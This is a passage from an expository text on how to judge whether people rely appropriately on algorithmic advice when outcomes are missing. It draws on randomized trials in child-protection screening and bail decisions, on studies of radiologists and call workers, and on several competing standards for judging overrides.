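In *Educating Intuition*, Hogarth (2001) similarly distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, so people learn the right lessons from experience. In a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician examined patients' tongues by hand, without washing between patients, and so infected them. Every new case seemed to confirm the physician's skill, so more practice would have increased the physician's confidence while infecting more patients.

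Hurricane forecasters work in fairly good conditions for learning when to override a model, much better than those in child-protection screening. A screening worker may become skilled at some parts of the job, such as getting a frightened caller to describe what happened, because the caller's response gives immediate feedback. But the worker may still have learned very little about which of the model's scores to reject.

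Someone can work with algorithmic advice for years and learn little about a particular tool. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients a year with a model's advice, disagrees with the model on 50 of them and later learns who was right in ten of those cases. After ten years, the doctor has seen 10,000 patients but has learned who was right in only 100 disagreements. If the hospital replaces the model every two years, only 20 of those concern any one version. Some lessons may carry over to the next version, but the doctor would need feedback to know which ones.

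Knowing a subject is also different from being good at judging advice about it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were more accurate on those questions, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. Most were students and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result may not apply to professionals. Even so, an organisation can't assume that people who know more will be better at rejecting bad advice. To find out whether its senior staff have learned when to override, it would need to check how their overrides turned out, including those whose outcomes the staff never saw.

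## Testing advice without an answer for every case

An organisation can rarely find out how every override turned out, but it can test whether advice helps on average by showing staff the advice in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the others, as the Swedish mammography trial did. This works even when nobody ever learns which individual decisions were right.

### What random assignment makes possible

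Suppose a county receives reports about 10,000 children and shows its workers a risk score for a random half of them. Over the next year, 400 of the children without scores go to hospital with an injury, compared with 300 of those with scores. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap this large, so access to the score prevented roughly 100 injuries.

Nobody knows which 100 children escaped injury. Some workers may have followed bad scores or rejected good ones, and the total includes the effects of those mistakes. The test only requires people to agree that fewer injuries are better. The county doesn't need a panel of experts to decide which families deserved an investigation, or an estimate of what would have happened to each child under a different decision.

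The comparison depends on three conditions. The first is that the groups are comparable, which random assignment ensures on average if the procedure works and nobody moves cases between groups.

The county must also record everyone's outcome in the same way, whatever the workers decide. If it counted only the injuries its own investigators found, a useful score could look harmful, because sending investigators to the right homes would lead them to find more injuries.

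Finally, the advice in one case must not affect other cases. Workers who learn something from the scores may apply it to families without scores, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the benefit. Competition for resources makes the benefit look larger than it is. If the county can carry out only a fixed number of investigations and the scores direct more of them to one group, the other group gets fewer. A gap of 100 injuries could then consist of 50 fewer in one group and 50 more in the other, with no overall benefit.

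### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, revised February 2026) describes a trial of this kind in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for randomly selected families. The score predicted a child's removal from home within two years. Removal is an imperfect proxy for harm, but the researchers measured harm separately, so they could test whether the score was useful without relying on that proxy.

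The tool was a fairly simple statistical model that relied mostly on a family's past contact with the agency. It didn't use the new allegation, and workers could already look up nearly everything it did use. They were free to ignore the score. Their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The trial's 4,681 observations are children, who appeared in 2,832 reports. One decision covers every child in a home, so the researchers assigned each household to a single group, and a family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Siblings tend to have similar outcomes, so 4,681 children provide less information than 4,681 unrelated cases would. The researchers allowed for this in their margins of error.

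The outcomes came from statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not the county investigated their families. Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can itself lead to a medical visit. In the table, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if access to the score had no effect.

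| Outcome | Visits per child without the score | Change with access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | 21% fewer | 0.068 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | 13% fewer | 0.112 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | 12% fewer | 0.335 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | 44% fewer | 0.063 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | 0.012 | 16% fewer | 0.585 |
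| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | 34% fewer | 0.142 |

The researchers also combined the six measures into a harm index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not. Teams investigated about 30% of children, and access to the score did not measurably change that rate.

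### Why agreement with the score would have missed the benefit

Teams that could see the scores chose different children to investigate, but they still investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, much as they did without the scores. A researcher who measured reliance by how often the teams investigated high-scoring children would have wrongly concluded that they ignored the tool.

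A team's rate of agreement with a score can stay the same even when the score helps the team find more children in danger. Suppose 100 children have high scores and 100 have low scores, and a team investigates 30 in each group. The score recommends investigating only the high-scoring children. The team therefore agrees with it about the 30 high-scoring children it investigates and the 70 low-scoring children it does not, or half of all cases. If 40 of the 200 children are in danger, the team's 60 investigations might reach 15 of them without the score and 26 with it. Agreement is 50% both times, although the team visits 11 more children in danger when it has the score.

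Several results suggest that something similar happened in Colorado. When teams had access to the score, the children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations on the index. The difference was largest among children with the top score of 20. When teams did not investigate these children, their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it (p = 0.070 for the difference). Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not.

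The teams had reasons not to investigate every high-scoring child. In the previous year, the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so visiting them again might have achieved little. State law also requires an investigation for some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history.

In their notes, teams with access to the score were somewhat more likely to mention siblings or custody (63% of discussions, compared with 59%) and to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior" (69%, compared with 65%). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. This is plausible, but changes in word use are much weaker evidence than the hospital records. The researchers also can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would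 have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

### How certain the benefit is

The fall in injury admissions is uncertain. By the usual 95% standard, the data are compatible with anything from about 43% fewer injuries to 2% more. It is encouraging that all six measures moved in the same direction, but one hospital visit can count towards several of them. The combined index gives a clearer result, but the researchers had registered the six measures in advance without saying how they would combine them. Other ways of combining them gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.100.

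Access to the score reduced the share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index by 60% (p = 0.004). This is the most striking result, but it warrants the most caution because the researchers had not planned the comparison and the worst 1% of 4,681 children is only about 47 children.

The random assignment also had faults. A coding error overwrote some families' groups, so the researchers excluded 238 children. The attempted repair made the software assign children with no recorded mother one at a time, then put all the siblings in the group with scores if any of them had landed there. Three siblings therefore had a one in eight chance of being in the comparison group, instead of one in two. The researchers corrected for this by accounting for the number of siblings.

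Another 80 children moved from the comparison group to the group with scores during the trial. When the researchers assumed, as an extreme case, that these children had no harmful visits, the estimated benefit on the index fell from 0.050 to 0.041 standard deviations (p = 0.101). The estimated benefit therefore doesn't depend entirely on these children, but its statistical significance is fragile.

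The same teams handled both groups, so the scores could also have affected children in the group without them. Grimon and Mills checked whether children without scores did worse on days when more of the other families had scores, as they would if the groups were competing for investigations. They found no sign of this, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

### What hospital records leave out

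If the researchers had relied on the county's records instead of the hospitals', they would have found no clear benefit. New reports fell by about 5% and removals rose slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

Hospital records miss children who go hungry, live in fear of a parent or suffer sexual abuse when no one seeks medical care for them. They also include many visits unrelated to maltreatment, since children have accidents in safe homes. If the score had made families more reluctant to seek care, harm would have appeared to fall even if no child was safer. Total hospital visits barely changed, which counts against this explanation.

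The records ended in June 2022, three months after the last families entered the trial. The researchers found no benefit among the quarter of children who entered last, perhaps because too little time had passed for one to appear. The records also do not cover harm that emerges years later in any of the children.

The harm index also leaves out the distress that investigations cause. Access to the score didn't change the overall rate of investigations, but it changed which families faced them. Investigations of low-scoring Black children became less common, and the researchers did not detect more harm among those children. However, only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so the researchers could have missed even a substantial increase in harm.

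### The comparison with decisions by the score alone

Grimon and Mills also conclude that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. Unlike the hospital results, this conclusion depends on modelling, because the score alone never decided any family's case. They took the comparison group, imagined investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, and compared this policy with what the workers had done.

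| | The score would investigate | The score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Outcome known | Assumed to be no worse without an investigation |
| Workers did not investigate | Assumed to improve by some amount | Outcome known |

The assumption in the top right favours the score, because it means cancelling an investigation never harms a child. For the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps. At every value they consider realistic, workers with access to the score had slightly better results than automation did under this favourable assumption, but the difference was within the margin of error.

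The paper's summary states that people and the algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation". The hospital results support only the weaker conclusion that there is no good evidence automation would have protected children better. The researchers' findings about who would face investigations have stronger support, since they require only a ranking of children by score. Following the score alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did on their own.

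### Judges and missing outcomes

Bail decisions also have the selective labels problem, but researchers still ran a randomized trial of pretrial risk scores in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes the trial as the first field experiment of its kind.

The judge had to choose between cash bail, which requires a deposit, and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without one. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw scores for the defendant's risk of missing court, being arrested again and committing a new violent crime, along with a recommendation based on those scores. The scores came from a checklist of the defendant's age and criminal history.

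Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out what such a trial can reveal. They define a correct decision by what the defendant would do on a signature bond, which allows two kinds of mistake:

- a mistaken release, when the judge grants a signature bond and police arrest the defendant again
- needless bail, when the judge demands cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it

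The court can count mistaken releases directly but not needless bail, because nobody sees how defendants given bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the score makes it possible to work out how much seeing it changes the amount of needless bail.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants.

| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
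|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 200 | 180 | 20 fewer |
| Signature bond, not arrested | 550 | 540 | 10 fewer |
| Cash bail | 250 | 280 | 30 more |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group contains about the same number, T, who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. In the first group, 550 of these people received one, so T − 550 faced needless bail. In the second group, 540 did, so T − 540 faced needless bail. The trial can't determine T, but the second number is ten higher than the first whatever T is. If T is 600, needless bail rose from 50 cases to 60, and if T is 700, it rose from 150 to 160. The score therefore led to 20 fewer mistaken releases and ten more cases of needless bail, a net reduction of ten mistakes.

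People may also think one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If needless bail counts *w* times as much as a mistaken release, then:

change in total loss = change in mistaken releases − w × change in correct releases

In the example, this is −20 − w × (−10), or 10w − 20. The score does more good than harm when *w* is below 2. (One line of the published article reverses the sign for needless bail, but its main theorem has the correct sign, as does the 2024 version by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues.)

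This method can be used with a single judge, whereas comparing lenient and strict judges needs several who hear similar cases. It requires that defendants' behaviour depend on the judge's decision and not on whether the judge saw a score. A judge who told a defendant what the score predicted might break this condition. The score in one case must also not affect the judge's decision in the next, and the researchers analysed only first arrests to make that more plausible.

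### What the score changed in court

In the analysis of 1,891 cases from Dane County, the judge's decision matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge could not see it and 75.5% when the judge could. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in mistaken releases, needless bail or the two combined. In Colorado, agreement with the score hardly changed, but children's health improved. The change in agreement is therefore not enough to show whether advice is helping.

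The researchers describe their estimates as fairly precise, but they could have missed a small benefit. The results cover about 40% of the enrolled cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings. All the decisions came from one judge, so other judges might have used the same score better or worse.

The definition of a correct decision also has limits. The method counts cash bail as correct for defendants who would be arrested again whether they received a signature bond or cash bail, even though cash bail doesn't prevent the new arrest. As in other bail studies, the records show arrests, which are only a proxy for crime.

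### Limits on what the score would do alone

The trial had no group in which the score made the decision, so researchers can only calculate upper and lower limits on how its decisions would have compared with the judge's. The judge decided 943 cases without seeing the score, and in 284 of them the decision differed from the score's recommendation. The score recommended cash bail for 195 defendants who received signature bonds, and a signature bond for 89 who received cash bail.

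The court knows what happened to the 195. If police arrested 60 of them again and the other 135 stayed out of trouble, following the score would have meant 60 fewer mistaken releases in this group and 135 more cases of needless bail. Nobody knows how the 89 would have behaved on a signature bond, so we consider the two extremes.

| If the 89 had received signature bonds | Change in mistaken releases | Change in needless bail | Change in all mistakes |
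|---|---|---|---|
| All would have stayed out of trouble | 60 fewer | 46 more | 14 fewer |
| Police would have arrested all of them again | 29 more | 135 more | 164 more |

In this example, relying on the score alone would certainly cause more needless bail, but the total number of mistakes could rise or fall. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such limits by combining information from both groups in the trial.

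Their real results had the same pattern. The score alone would have led to significantly more needless bail than the judge's decisions. For new arrests, the score alone made clearly more mistakes in total only among non-white defendants. The judge was clearly better overall if one case of needless bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as one mistaken release. Below that weight, the data could not show which was better. In 2024, Ben-Michael and colleagues also reported that the score alone made significantly more mistakes than the judge for new violent crime. The evidence that the score was harsher than the judge is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was less accurate.

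The same calculation works for any algorithm that can produce a recommendation from the recorded facts, including one that did not exist during the trial. The researchers tried it with Llama 3, an open language model since overtaken by newer systems, and found that it too would have imposed much more needless bail than the judge. They could test a current model on the same cases without a new trial. The limits would be narrow if the model mostly agreed with the judge about whom to release, and wide if it recommended releasing many people for whom the judge had set bail.

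### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

Neither trial shows whether people notice when a particular piece of advice is faulty. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied this using a technical fault that had made a child-abuse screening tool show call workers some incorrect scores. The researchers later knew what the scores should have been, so they could compare how workers responded to correct and incorrect scores, even though they didn't know which families the workers should have investigated.

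Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises the study and adds that workers used their experience and outside information to send some cases for investigation despite low scores. Such a worker avoids an error of omission, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Acting on a wrong recommendation is an error of commission.

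The result is reassuring, but workers may not have recognised that the scores were faulty. Workers who never looked at the screen would also agree less often with wrong scores than with correct ones, because correct scores better reflect the facts of the case. Suppose workers who ignore the tool investigate 70% of families whose correct score is high and 40% of those whose correct score is low. The table shows what would happen if the fault turned some low scores into high ones.

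| Correct score | Score on the screen | Investigated if workers ignore the tool | Investigated if the tool partly sways them | Investigated if they treat the displayed score as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Low | High | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Low | Low | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Comparing the first two rows shows whether workers follow wrong high scores less often than correct ones, which they would do whether they ignored the tool or were partly swayed by it. Comparing the last two rows shows whether the fault influenced them at all. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that workers changed their behaviour when the county introduced the tool, so they are unlikely to have ignored it.

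A fault of this kind is also not a random experiment, because it may affect some types of family more than others, and workers may find those families easier or harder to judge for reasons unrelated to the score. The study is from 2020, so its result may not apply to AI systems that explain their advice.

The corrected score is only what the model would have predicted from the right data, so it can still be wrong about the child. A worker who can tell that a score doesn't fit a family's records may be no better at noticing when a correctly calculated score is misleading, for example because the model wasn't given the new allegation. Rejecting a faulty score therefore shows some sensitivity to bad advice, but not that the worker made the right decision about the family.

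### What each design can reveal

| Study | What the researchers compared | What it reveals | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado child-protection trial | Random access to a score, with hospital records for every child | The value of giving workers access to the advice | Which decisions were right |
| Dane County bail trial | Random access to a score, with outcomes only after release | Whether access made the judge's decisions more accurate | The total number of mistakes in either group |
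| Faulty hotline scores | Responses to correct and incorrect scores | Sensitivity to faulty advice | Whether the decisions protected children |

Good results on one of these tests do not guarantee good results on another. Workers who ignore every score will not be misled by faulty ones, but a trial would find no benefit from giving them the tool. Workers who follow the score too readily may still do better with it than without it if it is usually right. A trial like Colorado's would detect the improvement but could not show how many children were harmed because a worker trusted a bad score.

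An agency deciding whether to buy a tool most needs evidence about the outcome it cares about. But a trial long enough to produce that evidence may take years, and it gives supervisors little help with training. To help with that, they could keep the score that workers saw in each case. If someone later discovers a fault, supervisors can then check which wrong scores the workers followed.

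## What counts as appropriate reliance when the answer is not settled

A randomized trial can show that a score helps social workers on average, as *Better Together?* did in Colorado, but a supervisor can't use that result to judge one worker's override. Suppose a call worker sees a low score for a family and recommends an investigation anyway, and the investigator finds nothing wrong. The supervisor could call the override a mistake because of how it turned out. She could also ask whether the risk justified it, whether the worker reasoned well, or whether the county's way of combining workers and scores is reliable. These are four different standards of appropriate reliance, and they can conflict.

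### Matching the outcome

In laboratory studies, researchers still usually judge each decision by whether the advice was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. Whatever the participants' reasons, the researchers called about two thirds of these overrides "detrimental" because the advice was correct, and the rest "corrective" because it was incorrect.

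Judging reliance by whether the advice was correct works well when outcomes are prompt and undisputed. A hurricane forecast can be checked against the storm's actual path, without anyone having to decide whether the forecaster's reasoning was sound. But this standard requires a reference label for every case, and labels from a second panel can reverse the judgment of whether someone's reliance was appropriate.

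Judging decisions by their outcomes also rewards luck. A worker who overrides scores by tossing a coin will sometimes be right when one who reasons perfectly from incomplete information is wrong. Over many cases, luck averages out in totals such as the number of children harmed, but that doesn't make the label on each decision any fairer. When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, most decisions under a sensible policy can look wrong in hindsight, however many cases the county collects.

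### Minimising expected loss

If the right answer is not settled, a reviewer can still judge a decision by the risks at the time. A decision's expected loss is the harm it would do if it is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. The best decision has the lowest expected loss, given what the worker could have known.

Suppose that missing a child who is being harmed costs 9, that needlessly investigating a family costs 1, and that investigators can always tell whether a child is being harmed. If *p* is the chance of harm:

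expected loss of leaving the family alone = 9 × p

expected loss of investigating = 1 × (1 − p)

The two are equal when *p* is 10%, so the county should investigate above that risk and leave the family alone below it.

The score puts this family's risk at 6%. Assume for now that it predicts harm itself and is well calibrated, so that 6% of children with this score are being harmed. The advice is therefore to leave the family alone. But the caller has described something that is not in the model's data. Among families with this score, suppose callers give such a description three times as often when a child is being harmed as when no child is. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. To combine it with the score, the worker converts the risk to odds, multiplies by three and converts back:

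odds from the score = 0.06 ÷ 0.94 = 0.064

odds after the call = 0.064 × 3 = 0.191

risk after the call = 0.191 ÷ 1.191 = 16%

The risk is now above 10%, so the worker should override the advice. Even so, investigators will find no harm in about 84% of such cases.

| Policy for 100 such families | Harmed children missed | Needless investigations | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the score | 16 | 0 | 16 × 9 = 144 |
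| Override it | 0 | 84 | 84 × 1 = 84 |

A reviewer who matched outcomes would count 84 of the 100 overrides as under-reliance, although following the score would have caused a much greater loss.

The calculation works only if the caller's description adds information that the score doesn't already reflect. If the caller repeats old reports that the model has already used, multiplying by three counts the same evidence twice, and the risk is still 6%. The county doesn't need to know exactly how strong the new evidence is, only whether its likelihood ratio is above about 1.7, which is enough to raise the risk past 10%.

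Critics could object that the probabilities and the relative harm of each error are as disputed as the outcome. A supervisor who thinks a missed case is only four times as bad as a needless investigation would set the threshold at 20% and call the same override wrong. If the county never learns what happened to the families it didn't investigate, the 6% and the likelihood ratio may be guesses.

Putting numbers on the disagreement still helps, because the worker and the supervisor can then see what they disagree about. At a risk of 16%, the override is right for anyone who thinks a missed case is more than about five times as bad as a needless investigation. The probabilities are also easier to find than an answer for every case. The county could estimate both probabilities by investigating a random sample of families with low scores and recording what each caller had said. Without such a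 sample, it would have to assume a range of values, which might be too wide to settle whether the override was right.

### Relying too little and choosing the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues apply the same principle to whole experiments. They begin by noting that, by the usual definitions, participants in the same experiment can rely on AI advice both too little and too much. In many studies, people with AI advice do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. But when researchers check the same experiments case by case, they often find that most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice.

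Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the facts of each case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right and always picks the better bet. They then imagine a second one with the same knowledge, who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. This gives two losses:

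reliance loss = ideal score − score of the constrained decision-maker

discrimination loss = score of the constrained decision-maker − the person's score

In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the person and the model agreed on 70 and were right on 60 of those. They disagreed on the other 30, and the person followed the model on 15 of those. Suppose the disagreements fell into two types that the person could have learned to recognise.

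| Type of question | Disagreements | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Unusual | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the model on all 20 familiar questions and none of the unusual ones, and scores 60 + 18 + 8 = 86. The constrained decision-maker can follow it on only 15 of the familiar questions and scores 82 on average. The person scored 79, and so lost four points by following the model too rarely (the reliance loss) and three by following it on the wrong questions (the discrimination loss). Telling the person how accurate the model is might reduce the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, the person would need to learn which questions the model tends to get wrong.

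For each recognisable type of case, researchers need to estimate the chance that the model is right and the chance that the person is right. This requires labels for enough past cases of each type, so the method still depends on ground truth. But a reviewer who has the estimates can judge a new decision before its outcome is known, or even if nobody ever learns it.

Guo and colleagues also measure both losses by their effect on the score, as a share of the most that combining the two sets of answers could add. This keeps trivial choices from counting as serious errors. If the person and the model are equally likely to be right on some type of question, the person's choice between their answers makes no difference on average. A researcher who judged each choice by its outcome would still label many of those choices as mistakes.

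In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI of similar accuracy. The researchers suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. A reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would probably have achieved little.

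The size of the discrimination loss is less certain. Because questions are rarely identical, Guo and colleagues treated each one as unique in their main analysis. The ideal decision-maker then effectively knew which answer would turn out to be right, so part of the apparent loss was bad luck that no real person could have avoided. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases, which is a fairer comparison. The experiments they reanalysed, from 2019 to 2021, are now dated, but the method applies to any AI.

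### Judging the reasoning

When nobody knows the relevant probabilities, a reviewer can still look at how a person used the advice. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) defines critical use as the ability to weigh an AI's predictions against knowledge that people have and the model lacks. A reviewer can assess this without knowing the outcome, but needs to know what the person knew, what the model's data contained, and how the person combined the two.

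In a randomized online experiment on child-maltreatment screening, Kawakami and colleagues tested whether people can learn when to rely on AI advice. Novices practised making decisions with the advice, at a faster pace than workers do on the job and with no real families affected. They came to disagree with the AI in much the same pattern as experienced workers. Their explanations showed that they learned when to rely on its predictions by using the written accounts of each case, which were not available to the model.

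This shows that novices can quickly pick up the habits of experienced staff, but those habits may not be good. Experienced screeners rarely find out how their overrides turned out, so they could have learned to disagree with the model in the wrong cases. Scoring novices on how closely they match that pattern of disagreement would give them credit for any errors the experienced workers share, just as scoring them against a panel's labels would reward the panel's shared errors.

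The case for judging the reasoning is strongest when a professional has to answer for the decision. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a paper on AI in health care, argues that doctors who can see how a model reached its recommendation can decide whether to keep or change their own judgment, and can improve their practice in the process. Judging the reasoning also covers cases where a person and an AI agree. Research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* suggests that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis without noticing that the model relied on an irrelevant mark on the scan would pass a test of outcomes but not a test of reasoning.

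### Radiologists who questioned the AI and those who did not

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) compares how radiologists used AI in three departments of Urbanside, the hospital where the researchers had also followed managers testing new tools. The researchers spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists work in 2019, and the study covered 40 radiologists and over 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result. In most of the cases they observed, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's opinion, and the AI gave no explanation.

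| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scans that radiologists can scroll through and adjust | Mammograms, sometimes with ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand |
| Usual response to a different AI result | Examine the marked area closely and reconcile the two opinions | Glance at the area and dismiss the result | Look again at the same X-ray and the atlas |
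| Effect on the final diagnosis | Regular changes | Few changes | Few changes |

Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung radiologists' approach "AI interrogation". In one case, the AI marked three possible nodules that a radiologist had not flagged. He examined each area, added two of the nodules to his diagnosis and rejected the third. All three decisions count as good practice under this standard because he checked the evidence before making each one.

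The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, most in less than three minutes. They quickly dismissed many of the AI's marks as harmless tissue they had already considered. The bone-age radiologists were puzzled by results such as 11 years and 8 months, because their atlas had only one standard image per year. They could not see how the tool had reached such a precise figure, and had only one X-ray to check it against.

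The departments differed in more than their willingness to question the AI. Radiologists in all three had positive attitudes towards it, but the lung specialists found their tool more useful, and CT scans gave them much more to investigate. If most of the marks on mammograms were false alarms, dismissing them quickly could have been a sensible way to save time for other patients. Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as unengaged, but a reviewer who judged by expected loss might approve of it.

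Lebovitz and colleagues acknowledge that, without full follow-up, it is unclear whether ignoring the AI led to more effective treatment. In one case, a breast radiologist asked a woman to return for more images because of a spot that the AI had not marked. A week later, a colleague judged the spot to be benign. Following the AI might have spared the woman a second visit, but nobody yet knew whether the colleague was right. The tools they studied are also several years old, and newer ones that explain their results might be easier to question.

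### Testing the reasons that workers record

An articulate worker can find a plausible reason for almost any override. They could investigate a low-scoring family because "the caller sounded worried", or ignore a high-scoring one because "the caller seemed to have a grudge". Supervisors who accept every reason that sounds sensible will therefore approve of nearly every override.

Supervisors can guard against this by having workers record their reasons before anyone knows the outcome, then checking whether each reason is informative over many cases. Suppose workers override 200 scores of 6% because a caller described an injury. If the description adds nothing to the score, investigators should find harm in about 12 of the 200 families. If it has a likelihood ratio of 3, they should find harm in about 32. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the county could tell whether the reason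 deserved the weight workers gave it. With only 25 overrides, the expected numbers would be 1.5 and 4, and chance could easily hide the difference.

The test also needs a fair comparison. Workers may cite an injury only when something else about the call also worried them, which would make an injury alone seem more informative than it is. To check for this, the county could look at all calls that mentioned an injury, including those where the worker followed the score. It would also have to investigate some of the families that workers left alone to learn how often the same description came from a family where nothing was wrong.

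The reasoning standard therefore needs outcomes for some overrides, though not all. If nobody can ever check a reason, a reviewer can establish only that the worker thought carefully. As with radiologists' know-how, careful thought is some evidence of quality but weak evidence that the decision was right.

### Judging the whole procedure

The family under county investigation or the patient receiving a diagnosis usually can't examine the worker's reasoning. They mainly want to know whether to trust the process that produced the decision. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) base their standard on this concern in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives good results. On their account, a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis that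 a doctor reached with an AI if the doctor, the AI and their way of working together form a reliable process for that task.

They group the evidence for reliability into three families:

- performance, such as accuracy, patterns of error, results for different groups, and how well people catch the AI's mistakes
- fit with the standards of the field, including whether the process predicts the right target and handles uncertainty properly
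- institutional practices, such as training, records of overrides, monitoring, and checks after each software update

Complementarity, in which a person with an AI does better than either would alone, is part of the performance evidence. Ferrario and colleagues argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI is always right, nobody can improve on it, but a doctor who always follows it is still part of a reliable process. A poor doctor and a poor AI can do better together than either would alone and still be wrong most of the time. Complementarity is also uncommon. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that, on average, people with AI did not outperform the better of the two alone. The studies are too old to show how well people perform with current systems.

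A reliable process can also include an unreliable AI. In an example from Ferrario and colleagues, Jack, a mathematics student, uses a language model that makes plausible mistakes. He asks it for alternative solutions, tests extreme cases and compares its answers with textbooks. His record of catching errors gives a friend some reason to accept the answers they reach together. Ferrario and colleagues still rate the reliability as low because nobody has properly tested the model for this use. Someone who counted only how often Jack rejected the model's answers could mistake his checking for aversion.

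Better accuracy may also not be worth the effort. Ferrario and colleagues subtract the cost of working together from the gain:

net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost of the extra work

Here λ is the smallest reduction in error that the organisation would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose examiners in a forensic laboratory spend 50 extra hours per 100 cases discussing results with colleagues and rechecking the software, and this avoids one error. If the laboratory requires at least one avoided error for every 20 hours of work, λ is 0.05, and the net gain is 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.5. A simpler procedure would be better, unless the laboratory considers each error serious enough to justify 50 hours of work.

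### Evidence of reliability when outcomes are missing

Ferrario and colleagues recognise that complementarity depends on ground truth and can be measured only afterwards. Their standard requires known outcomes for past cases rather than for the individual case, but a child-protection agency may lack those too. Good training and documentation don't make up for missing outcomes by themselves, because an agency could train everyone well, document every override and still investigate the wrong families.

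Alvarado, a critic of Ferrario and colleagues, points out that failures are hard to diagnose from outside a system. They reply that monitoring and procedures for escalating problems are part of what makes a process reliable. This is a reasonable answer for a hospital that eventually learns about missed fractures. But monitoring can find only failures that leave a record, and when the county wrongly decides not to intervene for a child, that failure may leave no record.

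An agency can fill in part of the missing record with a random audit. Suppose a county would normally leave 10,000 families alone but investigates a random 300 of them and finds harm in nine. That suggests a rate of 3%, or about 300 missed families, although the true number could plausibly be from about 140 to 560. The audit would also put 291 families through a needless investigation.

Consistency tests are cheaper because they require no outcomes. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose four for a language model that recommends one of two options:

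1. Ask the same question several times.
2. Reword it or reverse the order of the options.
3. Add plausible details to the case.
4. Move to a broader or related situation.

If the recommendation changes in either of the first two tests, Vardi and Sedoc give it no warrant, meaning no support for relying on it. If it first changes when they add details, its warrant is conditional. Suppose a model recommends an investigation but reverses its recommendation when someone adds that the father is in jail. The worker should find out where the father is before following the advice.

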